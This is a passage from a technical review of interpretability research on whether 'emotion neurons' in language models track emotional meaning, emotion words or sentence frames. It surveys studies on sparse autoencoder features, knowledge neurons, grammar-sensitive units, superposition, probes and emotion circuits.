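Studies suggest that word vectors usually contain the information needed to separate opposites. Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText are older methods that assign each word a fixed vector based on its contexts. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) found that vectors from all three, especially FastText, contain enough information to distinguish opposites from synonyms to some extent. In *Disentangling Latent Emotions of Word Embeddings on Complex Emotional Narratives* (2019), emotion words in GloVe clustered by whether they were positive or negative, and only a few dimensions contributed to expressing emotion.

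Finer distinctions seem to be weaker. *Emotional Embeddings* (2019) adjusted existing vectors to bring words for similar emotions closer together. In the best-performing set, the average similarity of words within an emotion category rose from 0.47 to 0.57. This increase suggests that context alone had only partly grouped the words by emotion. If language models inherit this structure, neurons for unpleasant vocabulary should be easier to find than neurons for disgust vocabulary alone. The inference is strongest for the earliest layers, because these vectors are fixed, while a transformer adjusts its representation of a word to the sentence.

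Some obvious controls also fail to separate a response to one emotion word from a response to its cohyponyms. If a neuron's activation drops when "furious" is replaced with "tall", the neuron may still respond to any emotion word. Replacing "furious" with "delighted" is more informative, because a neuron that responds to emotion words in general would stay active, while one that responds to anger words or angry content would not.

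### Inserting words into text without reasoning

The most thorough lexical test of a comparable claim concerns reasoning and involves sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained on a model's activations. Each learns thousands of directions, called features, and approximates every activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Several studies had reported "reasoning features" that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Such solutions also contain many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so the features might respond only to those words.

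Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. They compared how strongly features activated on solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with how strongly they activated on ordinary web text. For each combination they kept the 100 features whose activation differed most, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). They identified the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. They tried single words, short phrases and words with their usual preceding context, and classified each feature by the largest effect any of these produced.

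The results varied between models. The following counts are for the mathematics data, out of 100 features in each model.

| Effect of inserting the words | Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (*d* of at least 0.8) | 66 | 23 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 9 | 6 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 14 | 16 |
| Negligible | 11 | 55 |

Across all combinations, the inserted words had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the features. This range counts effects as small as 0.2, and choosing the largest of several effects raises the percentages. In the main results, the words had a large effect on 23% to 66% of the features. Even so, a few words were enough to activate many of the features that earlier methods would have classified as reasoning features.

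Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that the insertions had barely affected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find at least three of each. Ma and colleagues report that none of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and that Gemini classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

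The failure to find any genuine reasoning features is stronger evidence that large activation differences are a poor guide to meaning than that no feature responds to reasoning. To count as genuine, a feature had to not respond to reasoning phrases in other text and stay active when a paraphrase changed the wording, so a feature that responded partly to reasoning and partly to phrasing would fail. A capable model with ten attempts may also find exceptions for almost any feature, and the main results don't include a feature known to be genuine for comparison. Ma and colleagues also leave open that reasoning is spread over many features.

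They use a simplified model to explain why features might favour words. In this model, a reasoning text combines one stable cue, such as the word "wait", with content that varies from text to text. The cue lies along one direction, and the content is spread over many. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for every direction it uses. In the basic calculation, this penalty reduces each component by a fixed amount and sets components smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the content has a typical total strength of 1 spread over 100 directions, and the reduction is 0.3. The cue keeps 0.7 of its strength. The content components are typically about 0.1 each, so nearly all of them become zero, and less than 0.3% of the content's squared strength remains.

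This explanation doesn't carry over directly to emotion neurons, because ordinary training doesn't impose that penalty on a feed-forward network. The experimental result is more relevant, since the two kinds of unit may not differ much in practice. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoder features.

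An insertion test for emotion neurons would be simple to run but harder to interpret. Adding "wait" to an encyclopedia article doesn't add any reasoning, but adding "furious" to a neutral conversation may suggest that someone is angry, so a neuron that responds to emotional meaning might also become somewhat more active. The test would have to insert an emotion word without conveying the emotion, as in "She felt no anger about the delay".

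### Earlier claims about facts, relations and grammar

A claim about neurons for relations between things has held up better against one confound, repeated names in the prompts. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons for relations such as a person's mother. These could have been neurons for particular people if the same names kept appearing in the prompts for a relation. But most pairs of relations shared fewer than 11 subjects, if any. The exception was "mother" and "father", whose prompts named many of the same celebrities and whose neurons also overlapped extensively. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* likewise finds that overlap between the neurons for different relations isn't an artefact of shared subjects. Neither result rules out that the neurons respond to the words that express the relation. The equivalent check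 for emotions would rule out neurons that respond to characters' names, but not neurons that respond to words like "furious".

The history of "knowledge neurons" is closer to the emotion case. In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that a handful of feed-forward neurons store a fact such as the capital of Canada. Their method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds at each step. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues used the same method to study whether a noun takes "this" or "that" rather than "these" or "those" in BERT. They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The plural neuron appeared for every pair of plural determiner and noun they tested.

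When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, BERT became less likely to use "these" and "those", as well as "both", "several" and "various", which had played no part in finding the neuron. The change also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron follows how often words occur together, not the grammatical rule. An anger neuron could similarly respond to many anger words, including untested ones, because they occur in similar contexts.

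Zeroing the neurons also had a limited effect, changing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the correct and incorrect form. After a related method edited the weights of a feed-forward layer, GPT-2 answered that one should see a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edit had changed a link between particular words without changing what the model treated as true of the condition. A similar test would check whether an intervention on "anger" also changes the model's response to "rage".

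A different problem is that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on which texts researchers use to interpret it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* illustrates this with unit 221 of BERT's final output. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the unit most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date, and in novels they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. The units the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

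The same study measured how word frequencies changed with unit activations. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, so most links between a unit and a word depend on the dataset. This is a reason to test emotion neurons on several kinds of text, though a neuron that responded reliably to the word "furious" would still pass such a test.

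### Word detection as a step towards meaning

One could reply that emotion neurons do respond to words, but that this doesn't count against them. In "I am furious", the word "furious" conveys the anger. Any system that understood the sentence would have to register that word, and a neuron that did so would be helping to recognize anger. Ma and colleagues make a similar concession when they write that they don't treat lexical patterns and reasoning as opposites, because the two often occur together.

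There is evidence that neurons in later feed-forward layers respond less to particular words and more to broader patterns. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 passages that activated it most strongly. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were "shallow", such as the passages ending in "substitutes" that activated one neuron in the first layer. In layers 10 to 16, "semantic" patterns became more common, such as passages about television shows. When the researchers removed the last word from passages that activated a larger sample of neurons, activation fell less in the upper layers, so neurons there depended less on that word.

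But "semantic" meant that the passages shared a topic, and passages on the same topic tend to share words. The examples for the television neuron contain words such as "episode", "season" and "NBC". A neuron that responded to any of a few dozen television words would have produced a similar list. The removal test shows that upper-layer neurons use earlier words, but it doesn't show that they respond to anything other than words.

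Geva and colleagues also compared the word that each neuron's output most strongly promoted with the word that followed in its top example. In the upper layers, the two words matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. So the emotion neurons that Zheng and colleagues found near the top of Llama might become active just before an emotion word because they help to predict it, which would be another lexical explanation for them.

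Li and colleagues found that zeroing the neurons for an attribute of emotion, such as pleasantness, made RoBERTa worse at judging the emotion in comments. The size of the drop was related to how important that attribute is in people's concepts of emotion. This gives some support to their conclusion that what a model learns about emotions from language alone helps it infer emotion in new situations. But if the comments often named the emotion, the neurons may mainly have helped RoBERTa match a word in the comment to the emotion in the prompt.

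The reply is most convincing for neurons that respond to a word only when it has its emotional meaning. A neuron that is active on "blue" in "I've been feeling blue" but not in "a blue car" is using context to pick out the emotion. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that about two thirds of word-tracking neurons in GPT-2 ignore the sense of the word, which suggests that many neurons don't use context this way, at least in a small, old model.

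If detecting words is only a first step, later neurons should combine the result with the rest of the text, and some of them should also be active when the text conveys anger without naming it. Keeman found that probes can still tell emotional from neutral text when the emotion words are absent, which makes this plausible but doesn't identify the neurons involved. A neuron for "furious" in the first group of layers may well help the model recognise anger, and could be called an anger neuron in that sense. But it detects a word, so it would still be inactive on the passage where a father reads the withdrawal form with his brother's signature on it.

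## The rival explanation from sentence frames

English speakers tend to report strong emotions in particular sentence frames, such as "I can't believe that ___" and "I am so ___", often in the first person and often as exclamations. A neuron that responded to these frames could look selective for an emotion even if it responded to neither the emotion nor the words that name it. Keeman mentions this possibility alongside cohyponyms, but the two need different controls. Removing emotion words from a text leaves its frames in place, so a study could rule out every word detector and still have frame detectors among its emotion neurons.

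### How a frame could pass for an emotion

This explanation could easily apply to Lee and colleagues' dialogues. Gemini generated all of them from one prompt template, and balancing the topics across emotions doesn't remove phrasing that Gemini uses mostly for one emotion. For example, it might often have frightened characters ask "What if ___?" and angry ones begin with "How dare you". Such phrasing would be just as common in a larger set of dialogues, and it would also appear in the held-out ones.

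*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that language models learn frequent sequences of parts of speech from their training data and reproduce them in their own text. For the frame explanation to work, these patterns must also differ between emotions, which is plausible for Gemini's dialogues but is an assumption.

Suppose "What if" questions make up 6% of the tokens in fear dialogues and 0.4% in each of the other five groups. A neuron that is active throughout these questions has 75% of its profile on fear and an entropy of about 0.97. The hypothetical neuron for angry content has a higher entropy, 1.16, so the selection rule would rank the frame detector above it.

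A strict activity threshold would exclude most word detectors, but not necessarily neurons that respond to sentence form. Attention carries information forward through a sentence, so a neuron could stay active on every token after an opening "I". If characters in anger dialogues talk mostly about themselves, such a neuron might be active on more than half of the tokens. It would be only slightly selective, but the same may be true of every neuron that passes a strict threshold.

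Frames differ in how closely they are tied to one emotion.

| Frame | Emotion it may indicate | The same frame without that emotion |
|---|---|---|
| "How dare you ___" | Anger | "How dare you look so good at seven in the morning" |
| "What if ___?" | Fear | "What if we painted the kitchen yellow?" |
| "I can't believe that ___" | Surprise, anger or disgust | "I can't believe that he is guilty" |
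| "I am so ___ that ___" | Any strong emotion | "I am so tall that I hit my head" |

A neuron that detects the last frame, like one that detects the whole emotion vocabulary, wouldn't look selective for one emotion unless the dialogues used the frame much more for that emotion than for the others. But a neuron that detects "I can't believe that ___" could count as both an anger neuron and a disgust neuron, so frames could explain the large overlap between those two groups as well as content or vocabulary could.

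### Units that are sensitive to grammar

Sentence frames can explain emotion neurons only if models have units that are sensitive to the form of a sentence. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, which has as many layers and neurons as the smaller model that Lee and colleagues searched. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons that help Llama 3 8B predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word.

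They took unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and had GPT-4o-mini complete each one ten times. They kept a sentence only if the next word had the same part of speech in all ten completions and in the original. For each sentence, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to Llama's prediction, using the technique that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. In every layer, they selected the neurons that most often ranked among the top contributors for each part of speech. They used a statistical test to remove those whose contributions didn't depend on the part of speech, which left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

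When the researchers switched these neurons off, the part of speech of the predicted word changed in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. The effect was largest for adjectives (59.2%) and smallest for nouns (22.3%). The adjective result is relevant to emotion because "I am so" usually leads to an adjective. A neuron that helps predict adjectives could become active at "so", before the model has read "furious". If anger dialogues contained more such sentences than the other dialogues, the neuron would look somewhat selective for anger.

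The gap between 41.2% and 3.6% probably overstates how specialised the neurons are. Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose them partly because they strongly influence the output, while most random neurons have little influence on any particular word. Switching off equally influential neurons with no preference for a part of speech would be a fairer comparison. The method also finds neurons that help produce a certain kind of word, which is not quite the same as responding to the form of text the model has already read.

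A sentence frame includes relations between words as well as their parts of speech. One such relation is agreement, as in "the dogs bark" rather than "the dogs barks". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied agreement in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. For each set, they selected the 1% of units whose activation at the last token differed most between the two kinds of sentence. These units are individual values in the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons.

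The selection was stable. When the researchers split a set in half and repeated the search on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with about 1% when the sentences were labelled randomly. The units for one type of agreement overlapped with those for other types by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for grammatical phenomena that don't involve agreement. This suggests that the models treat agreement as a category to some extent, rather than handling each construction separately.

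Masking gave less consistent results. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units, but the loss ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek. When the researchers set the units to an average value instead, accuracy fell by 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random ones. Much of the difference between selected and random units therefore depends on the masking method.

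Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether the agreement units respond to changes in meaning. They replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentence grammatical, and searched for the units that responded to the swap. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. This is somewhat less than the overlap between types of agreement, so the researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar. But it is clearly more than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Many of the units seem sensitive to both grammar and word choice, so a neuron that responds to sentence frames may also respond to words.

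### Grammar with nonsense words

Familiar words make it hard to tell whether a unit responds to grammar. "The dogs barks" breaks a rule, but it is also an unusual sequence of words, and a model might react to the unusual sequence alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the words with invented ones while keeping the structure, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky".

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, used this control with six models, including two versions of Llama 3.1. They compared ordinary grammar with artificial rules based on word position. One rule makes "doesn't" the fifth word, so "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct. The models saw ten labelled examples and then judged whether a new sentence followed the rule. The researchers estimated how much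 each unit in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks affected the judgment, using a fast approximation of activation patching between the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence. They selected the 1% of units with the largest effects.

The models relied on largely different units for ordinary grammar and for position rules. The researchers then replaced every English word with an invented one and repeated the search. The units that mattered for ordinary grammar in English overlapped strongly with those that mattered for it in nonsense words. Masking the units found with English also lowered accuracy on the nonsense sentences, and more for ordinary grammar than for position rules. The models' accuracy was closer to chance on nonsense than on English, but the results suggest that many of these units don't depend on familiar words.

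These units may not all represent grammar. In the English examples, every incorrect sentence under ordinary grammar ends in an article, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could learn from ten examples to check whether the last word is an article, or the invented word that stands for "a". This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because checking the last word would also work for two of the three position rules, whose incorrect sentences end in "doesn't" or "when", yet the model relied mostly on other units for the position rules.

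A similar control for emotion neurons would use sentences such as "I am so florped that I could wug". If a neuron were as active on this sentence as on "I am so furious that I could scream", it couldn't be a detector of emotion words. It might be detecting the frame, or it might be responding to meaning, because a reader who has never seen "florped" will still gather that the speaker is in some extreme state.

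### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

A model may have units for grammar without using a sentence's form as a clue to what the sentence is about. Shaib and colleagues tested whether models can learn to use this clue. They took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. For each type of fact, they wrote sentences that followed a single sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague, so the sentence pattern indicated the type of fact, rather than a phrase such as "is located in". For example, a sentence about a place's country said only that the place is understood to have "a fundamental association with" that country.

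They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples and asked them to complete facts. Some test sentences used the pattern the models had learned for that type of fact, and others used the pattern for a different type. The instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter version had the following accuracy.

| Version of the sentence | Based on the pattern for this type of fact | Based on the pattern for another type |
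|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model had learned to associate types of fact with sentence patterns. Accuracy fell by more than half when a sentence used the pattern of another type of fact, even though the wording was equally vague. Replacing words with their antonyms should have changed the answer, but it made almost no difference as long as the pattern was familiar.

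A model that relied only on the sequence of parts of speech should have done well on the random-word versions, which kept that sequence, but accuracy was only 0.13. The antonym versions keep more of the original wording. In one of Shaib and colleagues' illustrations, only the last word changes when "Where is Paris located?" becomes "Where is Paris undefined?" The shortcut therefore probably involves the pattern together with some of its usual words. This is close to a sentence frame such as "I am so ___ that ___", which also combines a structure with particular words.

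Shaib and colleagues also studied Sentiment140, a collection of texts labelled by sentiment that was part of the training data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They used synonyms to reword the instructions that accompany each text. The model's accuracy was 0.85 with instructions they classed as familiar for a given text and 0.48 with the rest. This difference is weak evidence that form affects how a model judges sentiment, because they counted an instruction as familiar for a text if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and unfamiliar if not. A lightly reworded version of a failed question will often fail too, whatever the reason for the first failure. The experiment with Wikipedia facts is stronger because the researchers decided in advance which pattern belonged to which type of fact.

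That experiment shows what a model can learn from text in which form and subject go together. With emotion neurons, the problem could also arise from the dialogues the researchers use to select them. If Llama had a neuron for hypothetical questions, and Gemini used such questions mainly in fear dialogues, the researchers could select it as a fear neuron even if Llama had not learned that "What if" indicates fear.

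These experiments show that models have units sensitive to grammar and can use sentence patterns as shortcuts, so the frame explanation is possible. But none of them measured emotion neurons, so they don't show that the neurons Lee and colleagues found respond to sentence frames. To find out, researchers would have to record the same neurons while varying frame and emotion independently.

### When the frame carries the meaning

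The contrast between frame and content assumes that a frame has no meaning of its own, which is often false. In "a water", the article makes the reader think of a unit, such as a glass or a bottle. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, call this coercion. When a word doesn't fit its grammatical context, readers adjust the word's meaning until it does. Similarly, "Monday" in "I am so Monday today" doesn't name an emotion, but the frame leads the reader to look for a state the speaker could be in, and weariness is an obvious candidate.

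People can often guess a verb from its sentence frame alone. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) describes a 1999 experiment in which adults guessed which verb a mother had used while playing with her child. They identified 15% of the verbs from silent videos, and 51.7% when given only the grammatical structure of the mothers' sentences. Verbs for mental states, such as "want" and "think", were hard to guess from video but among the easiest to guess from structure.

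Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models also learn verbs this way. They trained small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children. One set of models learned from the original sentences. Another learned from sentences in which random words of the same type replaced the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around a verb, so that "you can eat your supper" might become "you can eat your one". A third learned from the original words in shuffled order. The models then had to fill in a missing verb or choose which of two verbs fitted a sentence.

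Shuffling the word order did more damage than replacing the neighbouring words, and it affected mental verbs most. In GPT-2, shuffling lowered accuracy by 9 points for mental verbs and 5 points for physical ones such as "push". This could be partly because the test sentences were in normal order, which models trained on shuffled text had never seen. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with nouns, replacing the neighbouring words did more damage than shuffling. So unfamiliar word order can't explain the whole pattern, and structure seems to matter particularly for verbs. The six mental verbs included "want" and "like", which are close to emotion, but the comparison included no emotion adjectives such as "angry".

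The evidence that models draw meaning from a construction containing a new word is weaker. Bonial and colleagues gave seven models pairs of sentences such as "Mary drained the bottle" and "Mary broke the wine". The first names a container to mean its contents, which is common in English, while the second does the reverse, which is uncommon. The models preferred the common type in 66% to 99% of pairs.

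The researchers then used invented nouns. In one example, four sentences described a "glempkit" as something one can rinse, cork and put on the stove, and in a fifth Jim sipped it. The alternative described an invented substance, which Jim then chipped. Two human annotators preferred the sentence with the container 94% of the time, compared with 49% to 85% for the models. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the size that Lee and colleagues studied, fell from 74% with familiar nouns to 53% with invented ones. With 60 pairs, 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. Part of the meaning also comes from the verb, since one can only sip a liquid, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the rest of the construction contributes.

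If frames carry meaning, whether a response to a frame counts against an emotion neuron depends on what the frame conveys. "How dare you ___" conventionally expresses anger, so a neuron that responded to it would be detecting one way English conveys anger without an anger word. "What if ___?" raises a possibility, which may be frightening or pleasant, so a neuron that detects this frame responds to meaning but not to fear. If Gemini happened to begin many disgust dialogues with a question, a neuron that detected those questions would not be responding to disgust.

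Sentences whose frame suggests a different emotion from the rest of the text are more informative. "How dare you look so good at seven in the morning" is a compliment. A neuron that tracks the speaker's anger might become active at "dare" but should be less active by the end of the sentence, while a frame detector could stay active throughout. The result therefore depends on the token at which researchers measure the neuron. The opposite case is a calm, third-person account of a betrayal, which conveys anger without exclamations or a first-person complaint. A neuron that responded only to "How dare you" and similar frames would not respond to it.

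## The view that single neurons are the wrong unit

Some researchers reject the assumption, shared by the explanations based on content, words and frames, that single neurons are the right units to study. In their view, a model codes an emotion across many neurons, layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention step), so a list of selective neurons would misdescribe the code even if every neuron on it responded to meaning. Lee and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they conclude from masking different layers that models process emotion in a "multilayered and complex manner".

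### Superposition and redundancy

Superposition is the idea that a model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. As a simplified example, four neurons can represent six emotions if each emotion activates a different pair.

| Emotion | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
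| Anger | active | active | | |
| Fear | active | | active | |
| Disgust | active | | | active |
| Sadness | | active | active | |
| Surprise | | active | | active |
| Happiness | | | active | active |

A later layer can identify the emotion from the active pair. But each neuron is active for three emotions, so none is selective for one, and each has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. Masking the two anger neurons would also destroy the patterns for fear, disgust, sadness and surprise. A text that is both angry and happy activates all four neurons, and so does one that is both fearful and surprised, so the two texts can't be distinguished by which neurons are active. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

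Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) gives this as a reason to avoid working with single neurons, since changing one can have side effects that are hard to predict.

Redundancy means that several neurons or pathways carry the same information. Deleting the 2017 sentiment neuron hardly affected accuracy because other units also tracked sentiment. If anger is coded redundantly, masking a true anger neuron may have no visible effect. The same model may also have superposition, which makes masking a neuron affect concepts other than the one being tested.

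A neuron can also carry information that the model doesn't use, as Antverg and Belinkov showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022). They criticised using a probe to rank neurons by how much they reveal about a linguistic attribute. The entropy rule has the same limitation, so emotion-neuron studies add a masking test.

### Where the information appears

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, examined whole layers in ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used people's short accounts of events, each labelled by its writer with the emotion they had felt. After two worked examples, the model had to name the emotion as its next word. They analysed only the accounts for which the model's answer matched the writer's label. This left at least 2,700 of about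 6,800 for each model, probably including many of the more explicit ones.

In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, probes on the last token improved until layer 10 and then levelled off. Tak and colleagues also copied activations from an account of one emotion into the model's run on an account of another. Copying attention outputs changed the answer most often around layers 9 to 11, and copying feed-forward outputs did so most often in slightly later layers. Zeroing the attention output at layer 10 clearly lowered accuracy, while zeroing it in later layers had little effect.

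The researchers suggest that attention in a few middle layers gathers emotional information from the text, and that feed-forward networks then process it. If so, a list of feed-forward neurons leaves out an essential step. Copying activations also worked better across three or five consecutive layers than in one, so no single layer seems to contain all the necessary information.

Attention could still be gathering emotion words. In layer 9, the last token began to attend to words with high emotional importance, but a word detector would also need to attend to those words. And if the model is about to output "sadness", copying its activations may transfer that word rather than an understanding of the event.

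Tak and colleagues ran a control in which the model had to repeat the first word of the account. This task depended most on the final layers, so the middle-layer result isn't simply due to the prompt's format. But repeating a word is very different from choosing a label, so asking the model to classify each account's topic would be a closer comparison.

Di Palma and colleagues found emotion information in early layers, in contrast to Tak and colleagues. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, attribute the disagreement to different prompts and datasets. They trained probes on five Llama and Gemma models, using several datasets. Some prompts contained only the text, some asked for the emotion, and some asked for the emotion and included two examples.

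On tweets, the result depended heavily on the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B (layers 0 to 31), accuracy without an instruction first reached its maximum of 57% in layer 3 and was 54% in the last layer. When a short question asked for the emotion, accuracy rose to 81% in layer 25. The same model and tweets can therefore suggest an early or a late location for the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar argue that a model keeps the emotion in its later layers if predicting the next word requires it, and may otherwise replace it with more useful information.

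However, a longer instruction that also asked for the emotion gave only 56% in the last layer, about the same as no instruction. So asking for the emotion is not enough to preserve it, and their explanation doesn't account for why the short question worked so much better. They also failed to reproduce one of Tak and colleagues' main results. They had little success copying attention or feed-forward outputs, even across five layers, and only copying the residual stream worked well.

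### Different neurons, similar directions

Maheswaran and Desarkar also analyzed several datasets with the entropy method that Lee and colleagues used. They found roughly 100 to 300 emotion neurons per layer with each dataset, but the datasets shared only about 10 to 20 per layer. That number fell below 10 when the prompt contained no instruction, so some of the shared neurons may respond to the instruction instead of the emotion.

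For comparison, two random sets of 200 neurons from a layer of 14,336 would share about three. The overlap is probably more than chance, but most of the neurons selected on one dataset would not be selected on another. This weakens any claim to have found *the* disgust neurons of a model. It doesn't prove that the model spreads the concept across many neurons, because the rule's sharp cut-off can exaggerate the differences between datasets. A neuron that is just inside the selected group on one dataset may fall just outside it on the next.

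Directions in the residual stream transferred much better. To find a direction for anger, Maheswaran and Desarkar paired angry texts with texts about other emotions, subtracted one activation vector from the other and found the main direction along which these differences varied. They then tested how often the angry text in a new pair lay further along this direction. Guessing would give 50%. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions from texts written by a language model scored 86% to 97%, depending on the emotion, on the personal accounts that Tak and colleagues used. Directions from the accounts themselves scored about the same. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are for the best layer in each case.

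The contrast between neurons and directions is good evidence that a direction is the more stable unit, but a stable direction may still represent vocabulary. If angry texts in both datasets use angry words, a direction for those words will transfer. For example, *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* finds that emotion directions lie in a plane defined by how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, and that positions along these two axes correlate with human ratings of 44,728 words. It proposes "lexical mediation" to explain the effects of moving a model's activations along these axes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report representations of broad emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but there is also a question of whether their probes respond to explicit wording.

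### Circuits for expressing emotion

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to describe how neurons and attention heads work together to produce emotional text. They say that Lee and colleagues' masking experiments produced "inconsistent or trivial changes", which they take as evidence of redundancy rather than a coherent mechanism. This is fair for anger and happiness in the smaller model, but not for disgust, where accuracy fell by 59 points. Wang and colleagues also note that earlier studies tested how models recognise emotions, while theirs concerns how models express them.

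GPT-4o-mini wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. In one of the 480 texts, a team's brainstorming session leads to a successful product launch. The prompt for writing the outcomes prohibited explicit emotion words. Llama 3.2 3B then replied to each text six times, once for each of six emotions. GPT-4o-mini judged that 98.85% of the replies had the right tone.

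For each successful reply, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input. Let *h*(*s*, *e*) be this vector for text *s* and emotion *e*, and let *m*(*s*) be the average of the vectors for the six emotions. In essence, the direction for an emotion is

*v*(*e*) = average over all texts of [*h*(*s*, *e*) − *m*(*s*)],

scaled to length 1. Since the text is the same in all six cases, subtracting the average removes whatever depends on the text alone.

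They ranked neurons by how far each one pushes the stream along this direction. A neuron's contribution is *n* × (*w*_out · *v*(*e*)), its activation multiplied by the dot product of its output weights and the emotion direction. On 480 new texts, they zeroed the top 2 to 128 neurons in every layer and measured how far the stream still pointed in the emotion direction, summed over all layers.

Zeroing two or four neurons per layer in Llama sharply lowered this score, and zeroing more soon made little further difference. Across the model's 28 layers, zeroing 56 to 112 neurons therefore had most of the effect of zeroing 3,584. Zeroing random neurons had little effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few neurons dominate emotional expression. Taken at face value, this supports the idea that emotion depends on a short list of neurons more than the idea that it is spread across many.

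But the test is partly circular. The researchers chose neurons because they push the stream along a direction, then masked those neurons and measured how far the stream still moved in that direction. Masking them should reduce the movement somewhat by arithmetic alone, and masking random neurons should reduce it much less. The experiment would be more informative if it also showed whether the replies became less angry or sad.

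The early plateau also doesn't appear in Qwen2.5 7B, the other model they tested. The following figures are average drops in the score across the six emotions.

| Neurons zeroed per layer | Drop for selected neurons | Drop for random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 298 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 472 | 3.1 |
| 128 | 632 | 9.8 |
| 512 | 807 | 41.7 |

Zeroing more neurons keeps increasing the total effect, though each additional neuron adds less. Zeroing four neurons per layer has about a third of the effect of zeroing 128. The evidence that a few neurons account for most of the effect therefore comes mainly from Llama, while in Qwen the effect looks more distributed.

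Attention heads in Qwen were even less specific. Zeroing one random head per layer lowered the score by 129 on average, more than zeroing the head selected for any emotion except surprise. Many heads may carry information needed for every reply.

Finally, Wang and colleagues combined neurons and heads from all layers into a "circuit" for each emotion, with a budget of ten components per attention or feed-forward step. They removed the emotion instruction and added typical activation differences for the target emotion to these components. In Llama, 99.65% of replies had the intended tone, compared with 91.22% when they instead added a direction to the residual stream. The gap was largest for surprise, at 100% compared with 67.71%.

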